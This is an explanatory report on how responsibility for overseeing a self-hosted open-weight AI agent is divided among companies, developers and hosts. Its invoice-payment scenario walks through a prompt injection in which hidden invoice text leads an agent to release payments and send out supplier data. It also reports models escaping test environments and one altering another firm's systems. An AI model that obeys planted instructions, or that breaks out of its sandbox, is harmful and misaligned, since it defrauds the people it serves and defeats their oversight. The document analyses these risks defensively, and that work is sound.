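# Who is responsible for overseeing an open-weight AI agent that a company runs in-house

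## What a company takes over when it runs an open-weight agent itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Most of the strongest models are closed. A customer of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini sends text to a server and receives text back, but never has a copy of the model. By contrast, a company can copy the weights of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi onto its own machines. It then needs nothing more from the developer, the organisation that trained and released the model.

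Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code. Few models meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So a company that downloads weights can run and alter the model, but usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

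An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps, such as reading an email, looking up a supplier and making a payment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses much the same definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but acknowledges that the term has no settled meaning.

When a company runs an open-weight agent on machines it controls, the developer cannot see what the agent does, and the company may have no one who knows how to monitor it. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do, notice when it goes wrong and deal with the damage.

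### The parts of a running agent

Suppose a wholesaler with 600 employees wants an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Its IT staff will have to assemble six things.

The weights are a set of large files. For most companies, the practical way to get them is through Hugging Face, a hub with more than three million models, according to an analyst quoted in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Many models on the hub are modified versions of a developer's original. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen alone, so a company can easily end up with weights that a stranger has already changed. The wholesaler downloads the developer's own version, and its staff fine-tune it, or train it further, on the company's past invoices.

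Serving software must load a model's weights into memory and pass requests to them before the model can do anything. Ollama is a popular example. Whoever runs the serving software can choose whether to keep a copy of every prompt and reply.

Even with serving software, a model only turns text into text. The harness makes it an agent by managing its prompts, memory, tool calls and permissions. This software sends the model its instructions along with an input, such as a new invoice, and the model replies with text that may request a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back, repeating this loop until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Because every action passes through the loop, the Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place to log, check and block actions.

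The wholesaler's agent has three tools: the accounts inbox, the database of supplier records and the payment queue. Each tool gives the agent access to data at a set level of permission, and the permissions matter more than the list of tools. A malfunction is a nuisance if the agent can only read a supplier's bank details, but it can lose the company money if the agent can also edit them. The wholesaler has granted both rights because suppliers sometimes change banks and someone in accounts no longer wanted to enter the changes by hand.

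The Forum distinguishes the model and the harness from the agent's access to tools and data. The model and the harness fail in ways that are probabilistic and hard to predict, but IT departments can limit access with the deterministic controls they have used for decades. For example, a company can hold any payment to a supplier's newly changed bank account until a person has phoned the supplier. This rule works equally well whether or not the model has been fooled.

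The company also takes over human oversight of the agent. Someone in finance may approve payments, someone in IT may read the logs, and someone ought to be able to switch the agent off. Approval steps are weaker than they look, because people click through them without checking. The Forum itself says some of these steps may create only an illusion of oversight.

An invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier arrives by email. It contains text that a person reading the page cannot see. This text says the supplier has changed banks and instructs the reader to update the record, release the outstanding payments and send the supplier file to an outside address for verification. This is prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The agent edits the record, releases 180,000 euros to a criminal's account and emails out the suppliers'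 personal data.

Security practitioners call the combination that makes the data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The wholesaler's agent has all three, and could hardly process invoices without the first two. One remedy that the Forum discusses is to let an agent send email only to approved recipients. That would have stopped the personal data from leaving the company, but not the money, which went out through the payment queue.

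Almost every part of the system contributed to the failure, so someone could blame a single party by citing only one part. The model mistook a line in a document for an instruction, the harness passed the instruction on, the permissions let one agent both change an account number and send money to that account, and no person had to approve the payment.

### Three ways to run the model

The wholesaler could have built the same agent without owning graphics processors. It could have called a closed model on the developer's servers, or rented an open-weight model from a cloud host, a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own hardware and sells access to them. The arrangement determines who holds the weights and runs the serving software. In each case the company provides the harness, tools, permissions and supervisors, at least if it builds its own agent rather than buying one.

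| | Developer's hosted model | Open weights through a cloud host | Open weights on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | The developer holds prompts and replies, if its terms let it keep them; the company holds records of tool use | The host holds prompts and replies, on its own terms; the company holds records of tool use | The company alone, if it keeps any |
| Who can block a request? | The developer, at the model; the company, in its harness | The host, at the model; the company, in its harness | The company alone |
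| Who can suspend the account? | The developer | The host | Nobody outside, since there is no account |
| Who can change the model? | The developer, which updates and retires versions | The host, which chooses the versions it offers; the company, if the host lets it fine-tune | The company alone |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* mentions that a developer hosting its own model can use content filters and has full control over the points of access, which lets it enforce its usage policies. The developer can also slow or cut off a suspicious customer's access.

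When a company uses an open-weight model through a cloud host, the developer is no longer involved. Customers can easily miss this because the host's service looks like the developer's own, with a web address, a key and a monthly bill. But the host, which is outside the company, still sees the traffic and can stop it. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for corporate lawyers, such hosts may also offer contractual protections, support and established security controls.

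How much the host can see afterwards depends on what it keeps. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, Morgan (2026) describes a range of policies. Some services charge less in exchange for the right to train on customers' data, others promise not to train on it but may store it for some days, and others keep nothing. Morgan runs Ollama and so has an interest in companies worrying about this, but policies do vary in this way. Morgan recommends zero retention by default, which is sensible for privacy but leaves the host with no second copy of the record to give an investigator after an incident.

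A company that runs an open-weight agent on its own machines takes over the work a hosting provider would otherwise do. According to Cooley, this includes access controls, infrastructure maintenance, usage monitoring, content safeguards, vulnerability management and compliance with breach-notification rules. The company may also lose the promise, common in hosted contracts, that the provider will cover certain legal claims.

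A company that holds the weights may replace them whenever it likes, as shown in the bottom row of the table, but doing so often takes weeks of engineering. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced a model inside a working application, 70% said that the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said that it took almost no effort. The survey covered all kinds of models, including hosted ones. A wholesaler that has fine-tuned its model would also have to fine-tune the replacement.

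### What disappears with the download

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that once the weights are out, a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They have an interest in open release, and wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models.

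A company that runs the model itself also loses the developer's central fixes. If a developer finds that a certain phrasing reliably hijacks its hosted model, it can patch the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the fix the same day. With downloaded weights, Tse and colleagues note, a fix works only where the people running the model choose to adopt it. The developer can publish a warning, but it can't send it to the wholesaler directly because it doesn't know who runs the model. The wholesaler's copy also now differs from the developer's model, so the wholesaler couldn't just replace it with a corrected release.

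The developer cannot take the model back once others have downloaded it, because their copies keep working. It can stop offering the download, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks can still slow the spread, and it can release a safer successor in the hope that people switch.

Even before open weights, not every agent had a developer watching over it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that providers of closed models have only a narrow view of what customers do with them. If the wholesaler's agent had run on a hosted model, the hidden passage in the invoice would have gone through the developer's servers, where a classifier trained on known injections might or might not have caught it. But the developer could not have known which bank account belonged to the supplier, because only the wholesaler had that information in all three arrangements. By downloading the model, the wholesaler lost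 one layer of defence, though probably not the most effective one.

A company can also weaken a model's safeguards itself by fine-tuning it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless data unintentionally eroded a model's safety guardrails. It seems plausible that training on a few years of invoices would make a model more likely to obey instructions planted in an invoice, but the research does not establish this. The developer tested the model before the wholesaler fine-tuned it, so unless the wholesaler repeated the tests, nobody has tested the version with access to the payment queue.

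Running the model in-house also has advantages, which are why companies do it. Sensitive documents can stay on the premises. No supplier can retire the model in the middle of a project or suspend the account over a misunderstanding. The company can also keep running the exact model it tested, which customers of a hosted service can't always do.

### Doing the work, answering for it, paying for it

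"Responsible" can mean several things, and in practice each can fall to a different person. It can mean doing a task, such as reading the agent's logs every Tuesday morning. It can also mean being accountable, which is answering for whether the task gets done, whoever does it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for damage, and a contract, a statute or a court determines who bears it, often long afterwards.

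The wholesaler might hire a managed security firm to monitor the logs. The wholesaler's finance director may still be accountable for the monitoring, and should expect questions if the firm stops doing it. Who finally bears the 180,000 euros is a separate matter. It could be the security firm, the wholesaler, an insurer or conceivably the developer, even though the developer never had the task of monitoring.

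Oversight, monitoring and incident duties are separate tasks. Oversight means deciding what the agent may do, and having the authority and the means to stop it. Monitoring means recording and examining what the agent does to detect failure or misuse, which a security firm can do without having the authority to stop the agent. Incident duties begin when something has gone wrong or nearly has, and consist of detecting the problem, containing it, investigating it, reporting it and putting things right.

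Much writing on the subject calls agent security a shared responsibility, which makes it less clear who is responsible for what. The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase and lists developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, the third parties an agent deals with, and users. It also says guidance for each party should match the layers that party controls. By that standard, the wholesaler has nearly all the responsibility, because it deployed the agent, built the harness and is also the user. Cloud providers have for years used tables to set out who does what under shared responsibility, and the law also assigns roles, such as "deployer" in the EU's AI Act.

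### How common this is, and how good the models are

Companies' use of open-weight models rose steeply in 2026, though estimates of the increase vary. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that open models account for 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. According to Constellation Research, the open-weight share of traffic through Vercel's gateway, which routes requests to many models, rose from about 11% in April to a record 62% on 22 August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share for models hosted by Databricks, a data platform, rose from 7.3% to 30.9% between July and November.

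The gateway and platform figures count only traffic that passes through an intermediary, so they leave out a model running in the wholesaler's server room. Constellation Research forecasts that companies will adopt open weights faster than they start running the models themselves, which sounds right.

Surveys come a little closer to measuring how many companies run open-weight agents themselves. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of the 79% who used open models, 51% ran them in production, or about 40% of the whole sample. The survey does not separate self-hosted models from rented ones. Morgan's claim that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on some of their desktops does concern local use, but it doesn't show that those companies run agents with access to payments. *The state of AI in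 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) covers agents of any kind. It reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars were scaling agents up, compared with 22% at smaller organisations, where the share had not changed in a year.

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a small survey with 102 qualified respondents, found that 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. A company that cannot identify its open-weight models cannot say who is responsible for overseeing them.

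The open-weight models themselves are only a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

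A wholesaler would probably not run the top-ranked model, since the largest models need a great deal of hardware. Mozilla estimates that the best model a single server can run scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics processor scores twenty-three below. That gap may hardly matter for reading invoices. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and closed models were almost equally accurate on the company's own benchmark of enterprise tasks. A vendor's benchmark deserves some suspicion, but the general result is believable, and it means that model quality will not stop companies from letting an open-weight agent handle the payment queue.

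There are three main views about who should oversee such an agent once it is running. The first is that the company running it should, because it chose the agent's tools and permissions and only it can see what the agent does and stop it. The second is that the developer keeps some duties after release, because it knows the model's weaknesses best and chose to publish the model in a form it could not recall. The third is that hosts, software suppliers, security firms and insurers should do part of the work, because a 600-person wholesaler is unlikely to have the staff for it and these firms can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

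## The view that the company running the agent is responsible

Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, sets out the principle behind this view in his July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that when an AI system causes harm, responsibility should fall on the people who controlled the relevant choices. For example, a model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions people have given the agent.

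The principle is fair because nobody has to answer for harm they could not have prevented. It also gives companies a strong reason to prevent losses, since they will have to answer for the ones they could have stopped. Holding a developer responsible for the wholesaler's missing payment check would not get the check installed.

Buytaert supports open weights but still holds developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. The sites that distribute models are responsible for provenance and file integrity, those who build a product around a model for its permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to driving, where governments set safety standards for carmakers, test people who want to drive, and can take away a bar's licence. But a company that builds its own agent and runs it in-house is both builder and user, so a principle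 meant to spread responsibility gives that company much of it.

### The case for holding the company responsible

Buytaert lists ways people can still stop an agent from doing harm: permissions, isolation, audit logs, rate limits, human approval and rollback. Once a company has downloaded the model, it controls all of them. At the wholesaler, a rate limit could have held back the second large payment of the morning, and rollback could have restored the supplier's old bank details. The developer cannot install them from outside. It could train a model that is harder to fool, but the wholesaler could still connect that model to the payment queue with nobody checking.

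Only the company holds the agent's logs, so it would be odd to assign monitoring to someone who cannot read them. The wholesaler could send its logs to the developer, but that would share the supplier data it may have run the model in-house to protect.

Even a developer with the agent's logs would struggle to interpret them. A payment of 180,000 euros to a week-old account is alarming at a wholesaler that has used the same suppliers for ten years, but routine at a property company that buys every building from a different seller. Only the company knows which of its payments are unusual and which mistakes it can reverse.

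On this view, the company chose to run the agent in-house and gets much of the benefit, so if it wants the control, it should accept the responsibility that comes with it. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons for adopting open-weight models, and warns that many organisations are not addressing the risks. NVIDIA (2026), in its Open Model Agreement, does not claim to own anything that users produce with its models. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said customers had told it that open weights put them "in control of their AI".

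Companies rarely start running a large model by accident, because someone has to approve the budget for the hardware. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that the smallest official version of the model takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four GB300 or eight B200 graphics processors, which are current data-centre hardware. Cooley advises companies to compare self-hosting with a managed service, given their own risk tolerance, before they deploy anything, so a well-advised company has considered the alternative.

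### What licences and model cards contain

Developers take much the same view in the licences they publish with their models, at least on financial liability. Many use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which are standard for free software. Under the MIT licence, users get the work "as is", without any warranty, and the authors accept no liability for damage arising from it. The Apache licence has similar disclaimers, except where the law requires otherwise, and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work".

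The French developer Mistral AI adapted the MIT licence for its own models. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps the disclaimers but grants no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. Such a company must ask Mistral for a commercial licence or use its hosted service. A wholesaler with 600 employees could well be over the limit, since wholesalers have high revenue per employee. It would then be negotiating a contract and could at least ask for the warranties that smaller users don't get.

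Some licences go further than an "as is" clause, which only keeps users from recovering their own losses from the developer. Mistral AI's Research License, which covers non-commercial work, requires users to indemnify Mistral, meaning that they must cover its losses if someone brings a claim over their use of the model. Whether any of these terms bind an injured outsider, such as a supplier whose data the agent leaked, is a separate legal question.

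Amazon's own licence for Ergo allows commercial use and fine-tuning but sets rules on use. Cornelißen reports that Amazon neither designed nor tested the model for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and that anyone who builds such a system bears the risk alone. For decisions about credit, medicine, staff or legal matters, the company using Ergo must arrange human oversight, run tests and inform end users. It must not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Altered versions without those safeguards are already circulating on Hugging Face, so an employee who picks one can put the company in breach.

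Amazon's rules assign oversight to the company running Ergo for certain uses, which an ordinary disclaimer does not do. But those uses do not seem to include paying invoices, and Amazon cannot see whether a company running Ergo on its own machines obeys the rules. Amazon also advertises how much Ergo can do from a single prompt with no further human input, including sorting a weekend's worth of customer support email.

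A company might look for more practical guidance in the model card, the page where a developer describes a model. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, Mistral AI's card for a model released in April 2026, offers very little. It gives benchmark scores, recommended settings and instructions for running the model, and describes the model's agentic capabilities as "best-in-class", but it has no safety test results, list of known ways the model can be fooled or advice on permissions. Its only rule on use is that users must not violate other people's rights.

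ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, attributes a much clearer statement to this card: "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". The sentence is not in Mistral's card on Hugging Face or in the shorter card in the company's documentation, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), which lists the model as deprecated since the end of October. ConductAtlas presents the sentence as an excerpt, but acknowledges in a note that the wording is a paraphrase and that it inferred the division of responsibility partly from what such cards usually contain. The sentence is therefore not a reliable statement of Mistral's position, though it describes fairly well the responsibility that the disclaimers leave with a company.

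NVIDIA also lists the model on its own site. Its page, *mistral medium 3.5 128b*, describes the model as ready for commercial use, states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it, and refers readers to Mistral's card, which contains no safety results.

### Control without foresight

A company can control an agent without being able to predict what it will do. The wholesaler chose to let its agent edit bank details, and could have chosen not to. But it didn't know how often this model would obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. A manager who thinks this would happen one time in a million will set different permissions from one who thinks it would happen one time in fifty.

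Ordinary software is easier to judge because the same input normally gives the same result, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow. A language model can process ten thousand invoices correctly and then fail on the next one because a criminal worded it to cause that failure.

The company cannot inspect the training either. The entry for *Mistral Large 3* in the European Open Source AI Index lists no information about the data Mistral used for pretraining or fine-tuning, although the model has an Apache 2.0 licence. During training, developers make decisions that affect every later user. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that downloads Kimi has no say in that decision, and Buytaert's principle leaves this part of the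 problem with the developer.

Some faults start with the developer. Mistral AI notes on the model card for Medium 3.5 that a configuration file originally contained a wrong entry, which made the model worse at handling long texts. Mistral corrected the file, but copies that other people converted using the old one still have the fault. A company running such a copy might control every permission its agent has and still not know why the agent loses track of long contracts, unless someone there reread the card.

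The company is the only party able to watch the agent, but it may not do so. If it keeps no logs, nobody can reconstruct what happened. Those who hold the company responsible can answer that keeping logs was also its choice. That is true, but it is less convincing for a company that employs no one able to read them.

### What the company agreed to

How far the company accepted the risk depends on what it knew. A company that reads an "as is" clause learns that it should expect no compensation, but not what might go wrong. If a developer's own tests showed that a model obeyed hidden instructions in one document out of twenty, and the developer published only the model's coding scores, a company that accepted the licence agreed to bear unknown risks. It is hard to say that it agreed to bear this one, which the developer knew about and could have disclosed in a sentence. The company's consent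 would be sounder if the developer had never run the test, because neither side would have known more than the other. However, a rule based on this distinction would reward developers for not testing their models.

Buytaert's own comparison with Drupal illustrates the problem. Someone who builds a website with Drupal is responsible for what the site publishes, and the Drupal project is not. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps the flaw confidential while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Blaming owners for an unpatched site is reasonable partly because the team told them about the patch. If a model's developer does nothing similar, the comparison gives less support to the view that the company alone should be responsible.

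A company may also have less choice about self-hosting than it seems. Amazon rents out Ergo through its cloud service, Bedrock, but Cornelißen points out that customers in the EU can use it there only with global routing, which may send their requests to data centres anywhere in the world. A company that has to keep its suppliers' data in the EU would have to rule that service out. It could still choose another model, so it is under pressure to self-host but not forced to. By contrast, some companies in VentureBeat's survey cannot tell which of their models are open-weight, so they cannot have weighed the risks.

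Developers also benefit when companies run their open-weight models. Mistral uses its licence to direct large companies to its sales staff, and its model card to recommend its paid service to anyone who gets poor results locally. Amazon earns money from Ergo on Bedrock, and hosting firms with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate contract with Amazon to offer the model themselves. Releasing free weights is partly a way to find paying customers. If benefiting is a reason to bear responsibility, developers should bear some of it too.

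### Limiting the damage without understanding the model

Companies have long run software they do not understand. The wholesaler has probably never seen the source code of its accounting package, and its contract probably limits what the vendor would pay if the package failed. If the wholesaler gave every clerk administrator rights and one of them emptied the bank account, few people would blame the vendor for not explaining the code.

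This is a good reply to the complaint about training, but the comparison with accounting software is inexact. The vendor of an accounting package is paid to provide support and fixes. Free software may have no vendor, but a competent programmer can read its code. Downloaded weights may also have no vendor, and a programmer cannot usefully read them.

A better reply is that the company can limit the damage even without knowing how the model works. The expected loss from each malicious invoice is the probability that the agent obeys it multiplied by the amount the agent can lose. With 180,000 euros at stake, that comes to 18 euros if the model obeys one time in ten thousand, and 3,600 euros if it obeys one time in fifty. The wholesaler doesn't know which probability is right, but it can limit the amount at stake. If it caps the agent's total payments to recently changed accounts at 2,000 euros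 a day, it can lose no more than that through such accounts in a day, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads.

A limit of 2,000 euros per payment would be useless, because the agent could make ninety payments. The payment system has to enforce the limit, since a model that obeys a criminal can ignore a rule in its instructions. The agent must also be unable to alter the record of when an account last changed. These controls don't require knowing how the model was trained, and they would also protect the wholesaler from a dishonest clerk.

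Still, an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. It can pay a genuine supplier twice for the same delivery, or misread a discount on every invoice for six months, and a limit on payments to new accounts would not catch either mistake. Tight permissions also make the agent less useful, and a company that has a person approve every step gains little from automation. To decide which checks it can safely drop, the company needs to know how the model tends to fail, and the developer is often better placed to find that out.

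## The view that the developer keeps duties after release

On the second view, the developer has duties that continue after release because of what it learned from training the model and running the first tests. It would have to look for weaknesses before release, publish what it finds, and keep issuing warnings and corrections while people use the model, but nobody expects it to watch the wholesaler's payment queue.

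### What the developer knows, and how far a flaw spreads

Developers tell users little of what they know about a model. NVIDIA's page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lists the amount of training text and the collection methods for both that text and the test data as "undisclosed". A company can run its own tests, but it doesn't know what the developer has already tried.

The lack of information matters more once a company alters the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that people who modify a model may be unable to identify the risks they create if they know too little about the original. They also concede that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. They expect rules on the original developers to be necessary, and think rules on those who modify models may be too.

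A flaw in the weights also reaches everyone who uses them. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads in a month for *GLM-5.3*, one of Z.AI's open-weight models. Many of those will be repeat or automated downloads. But if only one in a thousand led to a working agent, about 410 organisations would share the same weaknesses, and a criminal who found a phrasing that fooled one agent could try it on the rest. If finding the weakness takes two engineers a month, the developer would only have to do that work once, instead of each organisation repeating it, and most of the organisations don't employ such engineers.

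A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so it has more reason to look for mistakes beforehand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

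These arguments apply only to flaws in the model, and not to the wholesaler's missing payment check.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Z.AI accepts some of this reasoning. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI published a risk-management framework for developers who release powerful open-weight models. Tse and colleagues adapted it from an earlier framework for AI developers in general, which often assumes that a developer can restrict access, watch usage or undo a release. They identified the steps that fail once the weights are public and proposed replacements.

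The main replacement is a stricter decision before release. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced person could turn it into, since people can strip out its safeguards. They should also set a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous than they would for a closed model. They then place the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green model fully, should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and should hold back a red one. They should test again after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the model's ability to use tools.

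Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights last. Z.AI was cautious because the model was skilled at hacking. Z.AI writes on the model card that this skill "developed faster than we expected", although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

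The framework offers developers much less after release. Tse and colleagues write that developers' controls "do not travel with the weights", so the firms that adapt, host and deploy a model each need their own governance. Fixes work only if those firms adopt them. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes, and they leave the question open. The wholesaler's case is even harder because the company modified its model for an innocent purpose and may have weakened it by accident.

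The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways nobody intended and people struggle to stop it. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still count loss of control among the red lines that should halt a release.

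Recent incidents fit their reasoning. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a test and altered another company's internal systems. So open-weight models don't seem more prone to this behaviour. But Meta can cut off access to a closed model that misbehaves at a customer's site, whereas only the wholesaler could stop its own agent if it misbehaved. This difference matters most to a company running an agent by itself, and comparing how often each kind of model misbehaves doesn't reveal it.

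### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Tse and colleagues' source on harmless fine-tuning is a 2023 paper by Qi and others, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* It found that further training on ordinary, harmless data made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful data did.

In a later study of agents, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open-weight models on harmless examples of either using websites or writing code. They measured how many ordinary and harmful tasks each model carried out before and after fine-tuning.

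| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks carried out | Harmful coding tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% before, 22% after | 24% before, 62% after | 43% before, 66% after |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% before, 17% after | 27% before, 54% after | 63% before, 72% after |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% before, 7% after | 14% before, 57% after | 58% before, 86% after |

Some of the increase comes from greater skill. After fine-tuning, Qwen refused more of the harmful web tasks (13%, up from 3%) but also carried out four times as many, presumably because it had become better at using websites. Llama, however, became less cautious, and its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Closed models have the same problem. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on coding tasks, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 50% to 78%.

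*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) draws one explanation from earlier studies, which is that safety training is shallow and mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Llama's behaviour fits this. Before fine-tuning, all its refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned model start every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but it completed only 10% of the ordinary ones, down from 22%. They then used another model to search for better opening phrases, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3% and lowered ordinary performance by only 1.8%. A developer could publish such phrases with its weights, and a company that controls its own harness could insert them.

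Developers may also be able to make a model more robust before they release it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes three open-weight models that were each fine-tuned on a general set of questions and answers. Their scores on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30. The researchers then pruned some parameters from the original models and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned Llama model scored 0.04 instead of 0.30, but the improvement was smaller for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, which scored 0.15 instead of 0.22.

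A company can make its agent less safe without changing the weights. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines "skills", written procedures that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. Across five models and three benchmarks, harmless skills helped agents with ordinary tasks but also led them to take more unsafe actions when they received harmful requests. Skills written by experts had the same effect, which a developer would not see if it tested only the model without skills.

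There is also evidence that safety training can last. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models to act safely, then to be more helpful. The models acted as agents with simulated tools and handled mostly legitimate but risky requests, such as deleting files to free up disk space. They kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. The models were small, and the training method keeps each new version close to the last, which a company's own fine-tuning may not do.

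Plaut also found that all 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of checking the facts. An agent with that habit would change a supplier's bank details without looking for confirmation. If caution survives later training as well as it did in Plaut's experiment, one developer could make thousands of agents safer by adding it before release. But the safer models were consistently less helpful, so that developer's model might score lower on benchmarks than its competitors.

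All of these experiments except Plaut's measure how a model handles harmful requests from its own user. The wholesaler's staff were honest, and the harmful instruction was in an invoice. The results are good evidence that safety training is fragile, but they don't show how likely the wholesaler's accident was.

### Testing, disclosure and filters

A developer can test for much of this without seeing any deployment. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two most important techniques for open-weight models are filtering dangerous material out of the training data and auditing the model with full access to its weights. The institute values these audits because auditors can also test what happens after someone modifies the model.

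In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes how it assessed its Inkling models before releasing them. Its staff tested for misuse, including misuse of agents with tools. Four outside organisations also examined Inkling, and one, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. The company then fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, to see how dangerous the models could become without safeguards. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

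That is a reasonable test for whether to release a model, but a low standard for a company that wants to connect the model to its bank. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the technology company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models with prompt injections and other attacks and found weaknesses in all of them. A model can be no worse than these and still be easy to fool. The fine-tuning test also measured what a criminal could turn the model into, while the wholesaler needs to know how fine-tuning on a few years of invoices might change it. A developer could fine-tune its model on a few typical business datasets and repeat the agent tests. This wouldn't cover every company's data, but it would show whether fine-tuning easily makes the model less cautious.

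Test results help only if the developer publishes them. Z.AI's card for GLM-5.3 gives scores on sixteen benchmarks and advice on settings, but has no section on known failures. The most useful safety advice is in the footnotes. Z.AI let the agent reach only essential internet domains when it tested the model's hacking skills, to stop it from cheating. A company that reads the footnotes might decide to do the same.

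Z.AI reported no results on hacking benchmarks for the previous version, GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI ran its own tests and found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. Other developers also disclose little. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored better on average than the eight closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that even Thinking Machines' model card was much shorter than those of other American labs.

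Disclosure is risky because criminals can read model cards too. However, a developer can publish how often a model obeys hidden instructions in invoices without publishing the wording that works. That rate would help the wholesaler set its payment limits but would be of little use to a criminal, who can download the model and experiment anyway.

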